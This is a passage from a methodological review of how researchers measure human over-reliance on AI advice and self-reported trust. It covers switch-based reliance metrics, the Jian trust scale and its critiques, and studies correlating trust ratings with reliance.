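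If each right answer earns one point and an ideal person could tell in all 100 cases whether to switch to the AI's answer, the baseline is 60, from always following the AI, and the benchmark is 100. An ideal person forced to switch 69 times, as Ana and Ben each did, would make the 60 correct switches and 9 wrong ones, and score 91. Both losses are measured as a share of the 40-point gap between the baseline and the benchmark. Ana and Ben have the same reliance loss, 9/40 or 0.225, because 91 is 9 points below the benchmark. Ben scores 91, so his discrimination loss is zero. Ana scores 61, which is 30 points lower, so hers is 30/40 or 0.75.

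Ana needs to know which of the AI's answers to doubt. She switches more often than the ideal rate of 60 per cent, but lowering her trust in the AI could leave her with fewer right answers. If she dropped good and bad switches in the same proportion, she would get about 58 answers right instead of 61. In Lee and See's terms, trust that matched the AI's overall accuracy would not be specific enough to help her.

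Guo and colleagues found the same problem when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from the American law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their lost performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

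The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with pieces of text. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper estimate, which treats every AI mistake as one an ideal person could have spotted, and a lower estimate, which groups similar cases. They report the upper estimate and say the lower one supports their conclusions. But the upper estimate can make people look worse at telling good advice from bad than they are, because some mistakes look exactly like correct answers.

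Whether reliance was appropriate also depends on whether researchers judge the result or the decision. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier argument that if a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and a person 50 per cent, the person should always rely on it. Case-by-case scoring would still count her as over-relying whenever she gave up a right answer for one of the machine's rare errors. But given what she could have known, she made no mistake unless something about the case should have warned her. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did have such warnings, since their lookouts reported lights and discoloured water.

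### Does answering first change how people rely on AI?

RAIR, RSR and the switch rate all require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which may change what they do next. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, and that many real decisions involve no separate human judgement before the AI's advice arrives. Some designers want a first answer to change behaviour, hoping that people who have thought for themselves will be harder to mislead. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes earlier results as mixed. In one experiment, people who answered first agreed with the AI less, and in another, they and the AI together performed better.

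Spillner, Ringe and colleagues compared the two workflows in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026). Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Participants in the one-step workflow saw the AI's prediction immediately, while those in the two-step workflow made their own prediction first. Half of each group also saw which three facts about the student best supported the AI's prediction. The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance so that 4 of the 15 were wrong, and gave no feedback until the end.

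Participants in the two-step version accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong predictions (p = 0.001), whether or not they saw explanations. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. The stakes were imaginary and the AI was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real offices. But indifference doesn't explain the result well, because participants who didn't care could have kept their first answers.

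Across both versions, participants agreed with the AI 73 per cent of the time, and their final accuracy was also 73 per cent, the same as the AI's own. By Schoeffer and colleagues' arithmetic, these figures imply that participants accepted about 82 per cent of the AI's right predictions and about half of its wrong ones. The agreement rate alone would make their reliance look perfect, because it matched the AI's accuracy.

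In the two-step group, people switched in 35 per cent of disagreements. Switch rate and agreement rate correlated at 0.70, whereas a trust questionnaire correlated with each at only 0.25. Spillner and colleagues recommend the two-step version for studying how people's judgements complement an AI's, and suggest that the one-step version may suit real use better. If so, an over-reliance rate from a two-step experiment may overstate over-reliance on a product that shows its answer immediately.

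### Long factual text and code

Someone who asks a chatbot for a two-page summary of a tax rule, or for a working program, has no first answer to switch from. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing reliance on a single fact. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with objectively right answers, along with prepared responses, some correct and some incorrect. They could then measure reliance on correct and incorrect answers separately without asking participants for a first answer. This method measures reliance on the main answer, but it doesn't show whether the user also picked up a false detail from the explanation.

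Outside such experiments, researchers need to measure some other behaviour instead of switching, and checking is an obvious candidate. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) defines verification as what people do to assess the accuracy, credibility and sources of AI content, such as comparing it with outside sources or asking an expert. But people can check badly. In interviews for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), one student ran code, another went back to original sources, and a third took agreement between different AI responses as confirmation. The third method is weaker because two systems can make the same mistake, but researchers who only counted checks would treat all three alike.

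A person who doesn't check an AI output may also be relying on it sensibly, because she already knows the subject or because an error would do her no harm. Nor can researchers tell from the outcome alone whether reliance was appropriate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advisers that organisations offer their customers, calls final accuracy only an indirect proxy for scepticism and verification. A customer may reach the right decision because she caught an error or because the advice contained none.

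Researchers can more easily record whether people open a source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people rarely looked at the references in chatbot answers. ChatGPT users looked most often, but they hovered over only about 22 per cent of references and clicked on about 12 per cent. Most satisfaction scores were nonetheless above 4. The paper interprets this as a sign that people accepted answers because they seemed plausible, but says that the risk of over-reliance needs further study.

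Clicks are an ambiguous sign of checking, though, because a reader may open a page without reading it or confirm a claim somewhere the software does not record. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) reports a workplace survey in which 52 per cent of respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources in AI answers. The paper treats this as evidence of uneven checking and warns against using it as a direct measure of trust.

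*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes measuring the similarity between the AI's suggestions and what people finally write. This captures the AI's influence on the wording better than its influence on the facts. A user may correct a false sentence just by deleting "not", which leaves the text almost identical, or she may reword the sentence and keep the error, which lowers the similarity. If the AI's text was already correct, leaving it unchanged is appropriate reliance.

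Researchers can count how many AI code suggestions programmers accept. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry* (2025) cites a field study at the company ZoomInfo, where developers accepted about a third of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. That figure doesn't show whether they accepted the good suggestions and rejected the bad ones. Acceptance also partly reflects habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. A programmer may also accept a suggestion to read it properly and then delete it. Researchers could catch this by tracking whether the code reaches the finished program, and they could run tests to see whether it works, at least in the situations that the tests cover.

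None of these behaviours shows appropriate reliance unless the researcher also knows which parts of the output were right. For factual text, that means dividing it into claims. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) took a similar approach to complex fact-checking tasks, scoring people's reliance at the intermediate steps as well as on the final verdict. Suppose a chatbot's report contains 12 claims, of which 9 are true and 3 false, and a user keeps 8 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. She has accepted 89 per cent of the true claims and rejected two of the three false ones. These figures are useful, but they are not RAIR and RSR, because nobody knows what she would have written without the chatbot. They also count every claim equally, although the false claim she kept might matter more than the others, for example if it gives the deadline for paying the tax.

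The method works less well when a person and an AI write a text together over many rounds. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) points out that the quality of such a text is a matter of judgement, whereas the usual definition of appropriate reliance requires advice to be either correct or incorrect. A researcher can still check the dates and citations in a student's essay, but has no correct answer against which to judge the quality of its argument.

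## What do trust questionnaires measure?

Measures of reliance show what people did with an AI's output, but not why. In their review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) warn that most behavioural signs of trust are ambiguous, because workload and risk also affect what people do. For example, there is some evidence that people check a machine more when they have too little else to do. Asking people about their trust helps researchers separate it from these other causes.

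Kohn and colleagues counted 30 ways of measuring trust in automation, 16 of which use self-reports. Researchers most often wrote their own questions, typically a single one about how much the person trusted the system, which makes results hard to compare between studies. Among the questionnaires with a published source, the most popular by far was the Jian scale, a set of 12 statements.

### The Jian scale

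In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), which became a journal article in 2000, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues wanted to base a scale on data rather than on a researcher's theory of trust. First, seven graduate students in linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing and judged which of 138 words had to do with trust. The team dropped some words and added others to reach a list of 96, including "loyalty" and "betray". Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some considered trust between people, some trust in automated systems, and the rest trust in general. In a third study, participants rated how similar pairs of words were. The team then used cluster analysis to group the words that people judged to be alike, and wrote a statement for each of the 12 groups.

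People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust or something close to it, such as "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". Many researchers reverse the distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 into a single trust score.

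The HRI Scale Database catalogues questionnaires about people and robots. In its entry *Trust in Automation* (2025), expert reviewers criticise how the scale was developed. The developers tested words but did not report how they turned them into the statements that make up the scale, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements themselves.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

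Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension because the more closely people related a word to trust, the less closely they related it to distrust, with correlations of −0.95 or −0.96. These correlations were calculated across words, such as "betray", which suggests distrust about as strongly as it rules out trust. Because they were not calculated across users of a machine, they leave open whether someone who trusts a machine a lot must distrust it very little. A user might trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust the references it supplies.

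Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the scale after each. One system performed well and the other failed. The faulty chatbot said, for example, that the sky was brown. A statistical model in which all 12 answers reflect a single attitude fitted the data poorly. A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted better, though not well on every measure. On one index of misfit, which should be below 0.06, the single-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103.

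Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. Some of this correlation probably comes from the study's design, because a video of a failing system both lowers trust and raises distrust. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If the two scores were exact opposites, the second figure would be −0.41.

Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately. A combined score can hide differences between users. For example, a new user might average 2 on the trust statements and 1.4 on the distrust statements, because she has little reason to trust or distrust chatbots. An experienced user might average 5 and 5.6, because he trusts the chatbot with poems but not with references. Once the distrust answers are reversed, both score 3.9 overall.

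Scharowski and colleagues consider the experienced user's combination of high trust and high distrust best for a system that does some tasks well and others badly. This combination resembles Lee and See's functional specificity, but even separate scores for trust and distrust would not show which tasks the user trusts the chatbot with.

The two factors might also come from the wording. People can misread negative statements or respond to them differently, which can make one attitude look like two. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that there are independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but still use a single score because answers to the 12 statements are highly consistent. High consistency is a weak argument for a single score, since a questionnaire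 with two related groups of statements can also be highly consistent overall. Reporting both scores is safer because readers can combine them later.

### Can the scores show whether trust is too high?

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings. At least 100 reports had used it unaltered, so many published trust scores may be too high. The order of the statements could contribute, since all five distrust statements come before the first trust statement. Having seven trust statements but only five distrust statements could also contribute. Someone who tends to agree with whatever she reads and answers 6 to every statement gets an overall score of 4.3 after the distrust answers are reverse-scored. That is above the midpoint of 4, even though her answers contradict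 each other.

An upward bias does little harm when researchers compare two systems using the same form, because it should affect both scores. It matters more when they want to know whether people trust a system too much. Even an unbiased score would not answer that question by itself. If a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, researchers cannot tell from a score of 5 out of 7 whether a user trusts it too much, too little or the right amount. To measure calibration, they need to ask for something they can compare with the system's performance, such as the percentage of answers the user expects to be right.

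Researchers also often change the wording, for example from "the system" to "the AI". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes, usually without retesting the questionnaire. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used the Jian scale, points out that altering a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it.

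### A shorter version for AI

McGrath and colleagues tested whether the Jian scale works for AI by having people read short stories about AI systems. In the first of their four studies, some participants read that a virtual assistant had recommended a good phone plan the last time they used it. Others read that its recommendation had left them with poor reception and too little data. Average trust was 5.03 in the first group and 3.38 in the second. Stories about a self-driving car and a medical app produced similar differences. In the second study, trust was also lower when the assistant had put sponsored plans first without saying so. The scale therefore detects differences in competence and honesty, at least when a story makes them obvious.

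Answering 12 statements interrupts what people are doing with the AI, so McGrath and colleagues made a version with three. People rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. The weakest of the original 12 statements was about familiarity, which correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39. The language students in Jian and colleagues' first study had already judged familiarity unrelated to trust, but Jian's team kept the word because earlier questionnaires had used it.

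None of the three remaining statements mentions honesty, but the assistant that favoured sponsors still scored lower on the short version (2.92) than the impartial one (5.30). People may lower their overall opinion of a system for any serious fault, and so rate it lower even on statements that don't mention that fault. The short version is therefore useful for detecting that trust has changed, but less useful for finding out why.

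McGrath and colleagues also tested whether trust scores could predict reliance, but they measured the intention to rely, by asking participants to rate statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Participants' age, education, gender, general tendency to trust and the story they had read explained 63 per cent of the variation in these intentions in one study and 51 per cent in another. Adding trust scores from the short version of the questionnaire raised these figures to 85 and 88 per cent.

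These results are very strong, but no participant received a recommendation to follow or reject. Participants rated their trust and their intentions in the same sitting, while imagining the same assistant. McGrath and colleagues also chose the three statements partly because they correlated with intentions in the first two studies. They acknowledge that people do not always act as they intend, and call for tests against actual behaviour.

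### A scale for generative AI

Because chatbots hold conversations, people may develop feelings about them that they would not have about a pump controller. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a scale that includes such feelings. They took 63 statements from earlier questionnaires about machines, robots and personal relationships, and added nine from interviews and group discussions. After surveying 1,546 people in China and the United States, they cut the list to 22 statements, which fell into four groups. A second survey of 1,426 people supported this grouping.

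Competence trust covers how well the AI works. Affective trust covers emotional attachment, with statements such as "AI is my close friend". Benevolence and integrity cover whether the AI means well and would keep a secret, for example. Perceived risk covers suspicion and possible harm.

Four of the five perceived-risk statements are distrust statements from the Jian scale, with "AI" in place of "system". The same answer therefore counts as distrust in one questionnaire and as perceived risk in the other. Distrust and perceived risk are different, since a lawyer could trust a chatbot and still think it risky to use in a court filing. "The AI is deceptive" is a judgement about the system, so "distrust" is the better label. Only the fifth statement, "It is risky to interact with AI", is directly about risk.

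Sun and colleagues checked their trust scale against other self-reports. Trust scores correlated at 0.59 with how important generative AI was to people, at 0.44 with how often they said they used it, and at 0.38 with how addicted to it they felt. People who reported more trust tended to report more use, but these correlations do not measure whether they used AI well, and the link with feelings of addiction is a reason not to assume that they did.

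### Belief, feeling and intention

The statements in trust questionnaires cover several different things. For example, Moritz Körber's questionnaire, which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has 19 statements. Some are about the system's reliability, and others are about its developers or whether the person already knows similar systems.

| Subject of the statement | Example | Source |
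|---|---|---|
| Belief about performance | "The system is reliable" | Jian and colleagues |
| Belief about the makers | "The developers are trustworthy" | HRI Scale Database |
| Feeling | "AI is my close friend" | Sun and colleagues |
| Enjoyment of use | "I like using AI for chatting to relax" | Sun and colleagues |
| Intention | "I would follow the system's recommendation" | McGrath and colleagues |
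| General tendency | "My tendency to trust machines is high" | McGrath and colleagues |

McGrath and colleagues score intention and the general tendency to trust separately from trust itself. Kohn and colleagues say that many other questionnaires combine several concepts under the label "trust".

People can reach the same blended score for different reasons. Suppose one person completing Sun and colleagues' scale averages 6 on competence trust and 2 on affective trust, because she uses a chatbot to check spreadsheets and feels nothing for it. Another averages 2 and 6, because he enjoys talking to it but doubts its accuracy. The scale has six statements for each kind of trust, so if their other answers are the same, their total scores are identical. Yet she is presumably more likely to accept a factual answer without checking it.

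Including intentions or habits in a trust score is also a problem because the score then partly measures use, so the two will correlate. People who often chat with AI to relax are more likely to agree that they like doing so, which may explain some of the link between Sun and colleagues' scores and reported use. A combined score can also hide the cases that matter most for explaining reliance. The tenant who had lost some of her trust in chatbots, but sent her letter anyway because she had no time to check, would score lower on belief and high on intention, and an average would not show the difference.

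Trust questionnaires do not measure skill either. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, treats trust scores as evidence of what people believe, not of whether they can do a task correctly. Verí describes a study of 800 Israeli adults in which people who scored higher on some parts of a test of AI knowledge tended to trust generative AI less. Researchers also cannot rely on asking people how much they know about AI. In three studies that Verí combined, all from one research programme, self-rated and tested knowledge of AI correlated at only about 0.06.

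### Trust in machines, in one system and in one answer

A person can be wary of machines in general, trust a particular chatbot and doubt the answer it has just given. Researchers measure the general attitude, called propensity to trust, by asking about machines as a whole, usually before people use the system in the study.

McGrath and colleagues' first study shows why people's general propensity to trust machines is a poor substitute for their trust in a particular system. When the AI in the story had performed well, correlations between the two ranged from 0.41 to 0.67. When it had performed badly, they ranged from −0.09 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. One imagined bad experience seems to have outweighed people's general tendency. The pattern was less clear in the second study, which varied the system's honesty. People's tendency to trust other people mostly had no significant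 correlation with their trust in the AI.

The Jian scale and its short version measure trust in a system as a whole, but researchers judge whether reliance is appropriate for each answer separately. Two people could give the same AI identical trust scores even if one was much better at telling its good advice from its bad. To detect this difference with self-reports, a researcher would have to ask them to rate their trust in each answer before they learned whether it was right.

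### Can asking about trust change reliance?

Tracking changes in people's trust requires asking about it often, which might affect how they behave. Someone asked to rate her trust in an AI may start to think about its mistakes and follow it less. Psychologists call this a question-behaviour effect. In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) looked for it among 149 people who judged patterns in pictures with an AI's help. Participants answered a short or long trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of pictures.

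Schrills and colleagues found no effect of the questions on how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took, but an experiment with fewer than 40 people in each of its four groups could easily miss a small effect. People's agreement with the AI matched how reliable the researchers had told them it was, and had little to do with the trust they reported.

Kohn and colleagues note that interrupting people to ask about their trust can also make them perform worse. Asking at the end avoids the interruption, but people may not remember how much they trusted the system earlier.

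### An experiment with worsening advice

Researchers tracking trust over time often use single questions because they are quick. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used them in an experiment at Paderborn University and online. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated fakes, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice began at about 90 per cent accuracy, fell to 75, 60 and then 45 per cent, and returned to 90. At five points, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted, distrusted and used the AI.

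Peters and Scharlau report in their abstract that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but they report the opposite in their results and conclusion. Their statistical table seems to support the abstract. It gives a positive value, 0.17, for a comparison that counts the third trust rating as positive and the first two as negative. The third rating came straight after the worst advice, so a positive value should mean that trust had risen.

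If trust did rise as the advice became less accurate, the ratings moved in the wrong direction. Peters and Scharlau found no substantial change after the first drop in accuracy, to 75 per cent, so if trust fell, it fell slowly. When the advice recovered, people's ratings of how much they used it returned to their original level but their trust ratings did not, so participants gave advice of the same quality different trust ratings at the beginning and the end.

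Peters and Scharlau warn that single questions reduce complex attitudes to one number, and that participants may have answered the distrust question by reversing their answer about trust. Kohn and colleagues recommend that researchers who need a brief measure take it from an established scale instead of inventing one. McGrath and colleagues' short version follows this advice, but its three statements are all about trust, so researchers who also want to measure distrust have to choose additional statements themselves.

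## How closely does self-reported trust follow actual reliance?

In experiments with automation, people who say they trust a machine more tend to rely on it more, but the relationship is weak. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), which uses "dependence" to mean reliance, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance and found a low average correlation across people. Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), contains an earlier version of the review and puts the average at 0.15. A correlation of that size means that differences in trust account for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance.

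A correlation of 0.15 is small but has some predictive value. In a group where half the people follow a machine's advice and half are more trusting than the rest, a correlation of 0.15 between the two would mean that 57.5 per cent of the more trusting half follow the advice, against 42.5 per cent of the less trusting half. A researcher who guessed each person's behaviour from their trust would be right 57.5 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

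Patton did the review because researchers often count how frequently people follow a machine and call the result trust. That practice will often mislead when the correlation is this low.

### What the average combines

The 25 correlations in Patton's review range from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from one of Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, which had six participants. Another of their experiments, also with six participants, produced a correlation of −0.16. With so few people, an observed correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.97.

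A single study by Chien and colleagues supplies five of the 25 correlations and about half the total sample, apparently because its participants are counted more than once. The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is about 0.16, but it falls to 0.10 without that study. Patton also notes that one paper reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one, which may have raised the average.

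The studies also differed in how they measured reliance and trust. Some recorded whether people switched a controller on, and others whether they responded to alarms or kept working when no alarm sounded. Trust ratings could come from any questionnaire, at any point in the experiment. In one study of 98 people, trust correlated at −0.22 and −0.03 with responding to alarms, but at 0.20 and 0.13 with continuing to work when no alarm sounded. Averaging these correlations hides the difference between the two behaviours.

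Trust was somewhat more closely linked to monitoring. In studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Patton suggests that monitoring may therefore be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the evidence is thin, because the average combines three correlations, two from the same 35 people and the third from six people.

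### When the machine's reliability changes

Trust and reliance look more closely related when researchers vary the machine's reliability. Patton found that both generally rose and fell with reliability. Patton and Wickens later calculated that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. On that estimate, an improvement that raised average trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale would raise reliance by about 5 percentage points, if those units are comparable. A designer who judged the improvement by trust ratings alone would overestimate the change in reliance.

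Several studies in Patton's review found that trust mediates the effect of reliability on reliance. In a mediation analysis, researchers test whether reliability affects trust and whether trust predicts reliance among people whose machines were equally reliable. Mediation fits Lee and See's model, in which information about the machine affects reliance partly through trust. It can occur even when the correlation between trust and reliance is low, because the indirect effect may be small.

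Mediation does not establish that trust caused the reliance, because the experimenters controlled the machine's reliability but not how much each person trusted it. Someone who relied on the machine for another reason, such as a heavy workload, might later report more trust. Patton cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan's early suggestion that people want to trust the things they depend on.

### Trust in one piece of health advice

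Most of those studies involved alarms and controllers, not written advice from an AI. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure trust in a single piece of AI health advice. Their 385 British participants each read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment within days and self-care. They then read an AI's advice and chose again.

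Afterwards, participants rated five trust statements, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five distrust statements. They also completed the 12-statement Jian scale and a questionnaire about their propensity to trust technology. Only the 146 participants who had at first disagreed with the AI could switch to its recommendation.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
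|---|---|---|
| New trust statements | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Jian scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| New distrust statements | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

The order fits the idea that specific questions predict behaviour better than general ones. But the gap between the new trust statements and the Jian scale could be due to chance. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09, assuming that scores on the two questionnaires were as closely related among these 146 people as in the full sample.

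The new statements may also have an advantage that has little to do with trust. People answered the questionnaire after making their final choice, so some may have reported trust that matched what they had done. Someone who had just followed the AI's advice, for example, would find it hard to say that they felt uncomfortable following it. The correlations also reflect only how readily people followed the AI, because Kopka and colleagues counted every switch to its recommendation as reliance, whether or not the recommendation was right.

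### Dermatologists and skin lesions

To find out whether trust improves reliance or merely increases it, researchers need to know which advice was correct. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After rating each image, they saw a simulated AI's judgement and could change their rating. The AI was wrong on five images. The dermatologists also rated their trust in the AI on a five-statement questionnaire.

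Trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a recommendation. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.24. Küper and colleagues also report that trust explained 24.1 per cent of the variation in relative AI reliance (correctly switching to the AI's answer) and 21 per cent in relative self-reliance (correctly refusing to switch).

Those two larger figures appear to be mistakes. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained follows from the F statistic:

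share explained = F / (F + residual degrees of freedom)

Trust was a weak predictor of all three measures of reliance in Küper and colleagues' study. With the paper's 222 degrees of freedom, the F value of 13.6 for weight of advice means that trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variance, as reported. The F values of 13.9 for RAIR and 10.2 for RSR give 5.9 and 4.4 per cent, which do not match the reported shares. The square roots of these calculated shares are about 0.24 and 0.21, so the paper seems to report correlations as if they were shares of variance.

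Each extra point on the five-point trust scale was associated with RAIR about 5 percentage points higher and RSR about 7 points lower. More trusting dermatologists accepted more of the AI's good corrections, but they also abandoned more of their own correct answers.

Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the user. The experiment included 1,384 cases in which the dermatologist began wrong and the AI was right, and 569 in which the dermatologist began right and the AI was wrong. If the associations were causal, raising everyone's trust by one point would have led to about 69 more helpful switches and 40 more harmful ones. Accuracy would have risen slightly, but it would have fallen if the AI had been wrong in most of these disagreements.

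The dermatologists changed few of their answers. Their RAIR was 10.0 per cent and their RSR 85.6 per cent, and the AI improved their accuracy by about one percentage point. When people rarely change their answers, even a perfect measure of trust has little variation in behaviour to predict.

### Ratings before each decision

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports much higher correlations. Participants rated their trust after every problem instead of once at the end. Two groups of 30 laypeople answered school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, answering each before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. After learning the right answer, they rated how much they trusted the AI to help them, from 0 to 10.

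Srinivasan and Thomason compared each trust rating with what the person did on the next problem, if they and the AI disagreed. Across the three groups, trust had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer, 0.50 to 0.78 with over-reliance, and −0.90 to −0.74 with under-reliance. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

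The percentages show a substantial difference, but the correlations overstate how well trust predicts individual decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions of everyone in a group, calculated the switch rate at each trust level, and correlated those rates with the trust levels. Averaging the decisions at each level removes most of the unpredictability of individual decisions.

Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 20 per cent at a trust rating of 0 to 80 per cent at a rating of 10, with 30 decisions at each of the 11 ratings. Correlating the 11 ratings with their switch rates would typically give about 0.91, while correlating trust with the 330 individual decisions would give about 0.38. The higher figure measures how steadily the average switch rate rises with trust, and the lower one measures how well trust predicts individual decisions. One of the science-question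 groups would have produced roughly 330 disagreements, so the correlation with individual decisions may well have been closer to Kopka and colleagues' 0.35 than to 0.95.

A link of that size can still be useful. In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason used people's trust ratings to decide when the AI should intervene. If someone's latest rating was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. If it was above 8, the AI added a reason why its answer might be wrong. They tested this with both the simulated AI and a real language model, Llama 3.1. Without the interventions, people with low trust rejected 65.1 per cent of Llama's right answers, and people with high trust accepted 56.4 per cent of its wrong ones. With the interventions, those rates fell to 44.4 and 42.4 per cent.

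Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept the AI's advice reduced over-reliance when their trust was high, but showing them a ten-second message that the AI was thinking helped little when their trust was low.

In the experiments with the simulated AI, timed explanations generally helped more than explanations on every problem. Showing doctors explanations that supported the AI's answer on every problem made their diagnoses less accurate. This suggests that the ratings identified moments when people needed help. But Srinivasan and Thomason did not test showing explanations equally often at random moments, so part of the benefit may have come from showing fewer explanations. They also acknowledge that high trust isn't necessarily excessive if the AI is much more accurate than the user.

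Asking for a rating after every problem would be tiresome in an ordinary product, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each interaction. They used the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, the difference between its accuracy and the person's, running scores that gave recent results more weight, and a trained statistical model. On new users, these estimates correlated with the actual ratings at between 0.25 and 0.51, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. The ratings contained information that the AI's track record did not, though some of it may only have reflected differences in how people use a 0-to-10 scale. People who gave ratings switched in 48.6 per cent of disagreements, compared with 49.9 per cent for people who did not, so collecting the ratings seems to have had little effect on behaviour.

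### Comparing people, or following one person

The pooled decisions mix two kinds of difference. Some people trust the AI more than others do, and each person also trusts it more at some times than at others. These differences can have opposite relationships with reliance, as in this invented example:

| | Trust rating | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carla, first week | 3 | 50% |
| Carla, second week | 4 | 60% |
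| Carla, third week | 5 | 70% |
| Dev, first week | 7 | 30% |
| Dev, second week | 8 | 40% |
| Dev, third week | 9 | 50% |

Carla and Dev both switch more often whenever their trust rises, so trust predicts reliance perfectly for each of them. Yet Dev reports more trust than Carla and switches less, perhaps because he is more confident in his own answers or rates everything generously. Across all six rows, the correlation between trust and switching is −0.48.

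In the pasteurisation experiments, too, trust and reliance may have been strongly related within each operator, even though the correlations across operators were slightly negative. Patton lists three of these correlations from Lee and Moray's work, between −0.23 and −0.17. But Lee's model of operators' trust ratings over time, which also included their self-confidence and habits, accounted for most of the variation in their use of the controllers.

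This limits what we can conclude from Patton's average. Patton argues that if trust and reliance are only weakly related, calibrating people's trust matters less for getting them to use automation properly and more for reducing stress. An operator who must depend on a system she distrusts may worry about it and neglect her other work. That is a good reason to care about trust, but the argument about use goes too far. Comparing different people cannot settle whether better-calibrated trust would improve a person's reliance, because that depends on what happens when that person's own trust changes.

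Pooling different experimental groups can cause the same problem. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, trust correlated at 0.43 with following the AI's recommendation across all participants. But within the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, the reported correlations were −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. This reversal could occur if the groups with higher average trust also followed the AI more, or if one of the analyses coded a measure backwards. The result is therefore safer to use as a warning about pooling than as evidence that trust reduces reliance.

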